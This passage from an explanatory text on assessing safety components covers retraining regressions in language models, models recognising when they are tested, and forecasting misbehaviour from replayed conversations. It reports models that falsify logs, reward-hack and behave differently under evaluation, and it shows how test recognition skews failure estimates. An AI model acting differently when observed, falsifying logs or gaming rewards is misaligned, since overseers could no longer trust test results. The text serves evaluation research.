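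Even this figure is valid only if the flagged demands are of the same kind as before. If the earlier ones came from a dirty lens and the new ones come from snow, the 30 tests are weak evidence about the new ones. Testers have to collect flagged demands, determine the correct answers and measure how often the detector fails. They also need a sample of unflagged demands, because the detector may miss a person in a grey coat against fog even when the picture is ordinary enough not to be flagged.

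The alarm can reduce risk directly if the cart stops whenever it sounds. Testers can then measure the pfd of the detector and the alarm together and count the extra stops towards the rate of unnecessary braking.

### A corrected line and a retrained network

When a programmer corrects conventional code, an analyst can often tell which demands the correction affects. At the access gate, deleting Michael's incorrect record changes only the sessions in which somebody uses his card, so the test results for the other nine employees remain valid.

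Retraining has no such boundary, and it may turn correct answers into wrong ones even when they are unrelated to the reason for the update. Researchers call such a change a negative flip.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in five pairs of successive open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the five pairs.

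| Test set | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Formerly correct answers that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| Multiple choice (GPQA) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |

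The overall failure probability fell in 29 of the 30 comparisons, even though many individual answers got worse. Some of the answers that went from right to wrong on the multiple-choice sets had probably been lucky guesses, since accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing. These models also fail far more often than a safety component is allowed to, and a new model generation is a bigger change than retraining a detector on a few more pictures.

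Still, when a component already passes nearly every demand, an update can improve it only slightly but can make it much worse. If retraining turns only 0.2% of the illustrative detector's correct answers into errors, its pfd rises above the target of 0.001. The average can also improve while performance in one scenario gets worse, for example if the new version does better in daylight but worse in fog.

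Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could predict the flips, such as the new model's confidence or the change in its output probabilities. No signal was consistently the best. They also tried sending the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. This repaired 40% of the flips in one case, but accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases they report in detail, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one answered correctly.

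Developers can train a new version to reduce negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work that constrains training to keep their rate within a limit, possibly zero. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method meant to preserve the margin by which an image classifier scores the right class above the others, though the classifier may then learn newly added classes less well. A low rate on the training examples doesn't prove a low rate in use, so the new version needs its own tests.

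### Carrying confidence to the next version

The testers can rerun the recorded demands on the new version, as long as the developer has not used them for training or for choosing between candidate versions. If the new version has no failures, the test supports the same bound as before.

The old test results are harder to reuse. One approach is to limit what the update can do. For example, the old detector can keep running unchanged beside the new one, with the cart braking if either reports a person. The pair can miss a person only when the old detector does, so the old bound still holds, provided both detectors respond in time. However, the cart will make more unnecessary stops.

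An assessor can also state how confident they are that an update did not make the detector worse. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old detector's pfd is at most 0.0001, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new detector's pfd is at most 0.0001. With the conservative Bayesian formula, about 1,340 failure-free tests of the new version then give 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.001.

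Using the old version's probability distribution as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose the old detector has a pfd of 0.0001 with probability 0.9 and 0.01 with probability 0.1, and the update improves a bad detector from 0.01 to 0.002. A detector with a pfd of 0.002 still misses the target of 0.001, but it is much more likely to pass 1,000 tests without a failure than one with a pfd of 0.01. After 1,000 successes, the old distribution would give a probability of 0.0005% that the detector is bad, while the correct figure is 1.6%. Zhao points to a 2020 paper by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues on replacing a system with one thought to be better.

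For a language model, the assessor must also justify the 90%. A higher score on a public test set is weak support unless the test set resembles the actual use.

### When the component recognises a test

All of these methods assume that the component responds to a test as it would to a real demand. A detector with fixed parameters does so if the test rig delivers the same pictures as the camera. A language model may answer differently if it detects signs that the situation is artificial.

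Studies from 2025 found that open-weight models can recognise when they are being tested, and developers have reported the same of their own models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tracks this recognition through an experimental run from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests it stayed at zero. The effect may therefore be concentrated in tests for severe misbehaviour, where a risk assessment most needs trustworthy figures.

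A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. On many of the alignment tests in the same run, the model often reasoned about oversight or scoring, yet its rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high. An assessor therefore can't assume that the test results err in a known direction.

An assessor also can't conclude that a model hasn't recognised a test just because its output doesn't mention one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activations of six open-weight models on test prompts and ordinary users' prompts. In every model, a simple measure of the activations ranked a test prompt and an ordinary user's prompt correctly more than 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognised a test, so what a model writes is a poor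 guide to whether its activations distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The measure may partly reflect differences in style between the prompts, and the experiment doesn't show that the models acted on the distinction.

Training can make the problem harder to detect. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests checks whether a model will falsify a log. Late in capability training, the model reasoned about oversight or scoring in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released model, these rates were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the released model acts well for better reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight and scoring.

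More tests can't settle the question. Let $r$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $q_r$ its failure probability on those and $q_u$ its failure probability on all others. The observed failure rate tends towards

$$r\,q_r + (1-r)\,q_u$$

If the model never mistakes a real demand for a test, the risk assessment needs $q_u$. Suppose $q_u$ is 0.001, and the model recognises 99% of tests and never fails on those. A large campaign will then give a pfd of about 0.00001, a hundred times too low, and further tests will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the model recognises every test, the chance of success does not depend on $q_u$, so the results give no information about it. In Bishop and Povyakalo's method, real demands are then a class with no tests, and the bound is 1.

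If the 20.6% included every test the model recognised, 2,995 failure-free tests would still count as about 2,380 and support a bound of 0.0013. But nobody can be sure of that share. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

### Evidence from real use

Real demands are the best remedy, because they contain no signs of a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model, so the forecast made from the simulated answers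 can be checked.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming unchanged rates in only 11 of 20 categories.

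The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, which means earning credit without doing the task as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools the model can use. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

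The models mentioned being tested about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in conventional tests. This is encouraging, though the evidence again depends on what the models write. The sample also excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, so a risk assessment covering them would need other evidence. Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead, but OpenAI cautions that older ones may miss failures that occur in current use.

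Failures can be counted after release without simulation, but someone has to check a random sample of outputs, including those that drew no complaint. Users also encounter the failures before they are counted. For severe failures, it is safer to run the new version on live demands while something else keeps control. In the illustrative yard, the old detector could keep operating the brakes while the new one only records its outputs. Each person who steps out is then a real demand on both versions, though these demands accumulate slowly.
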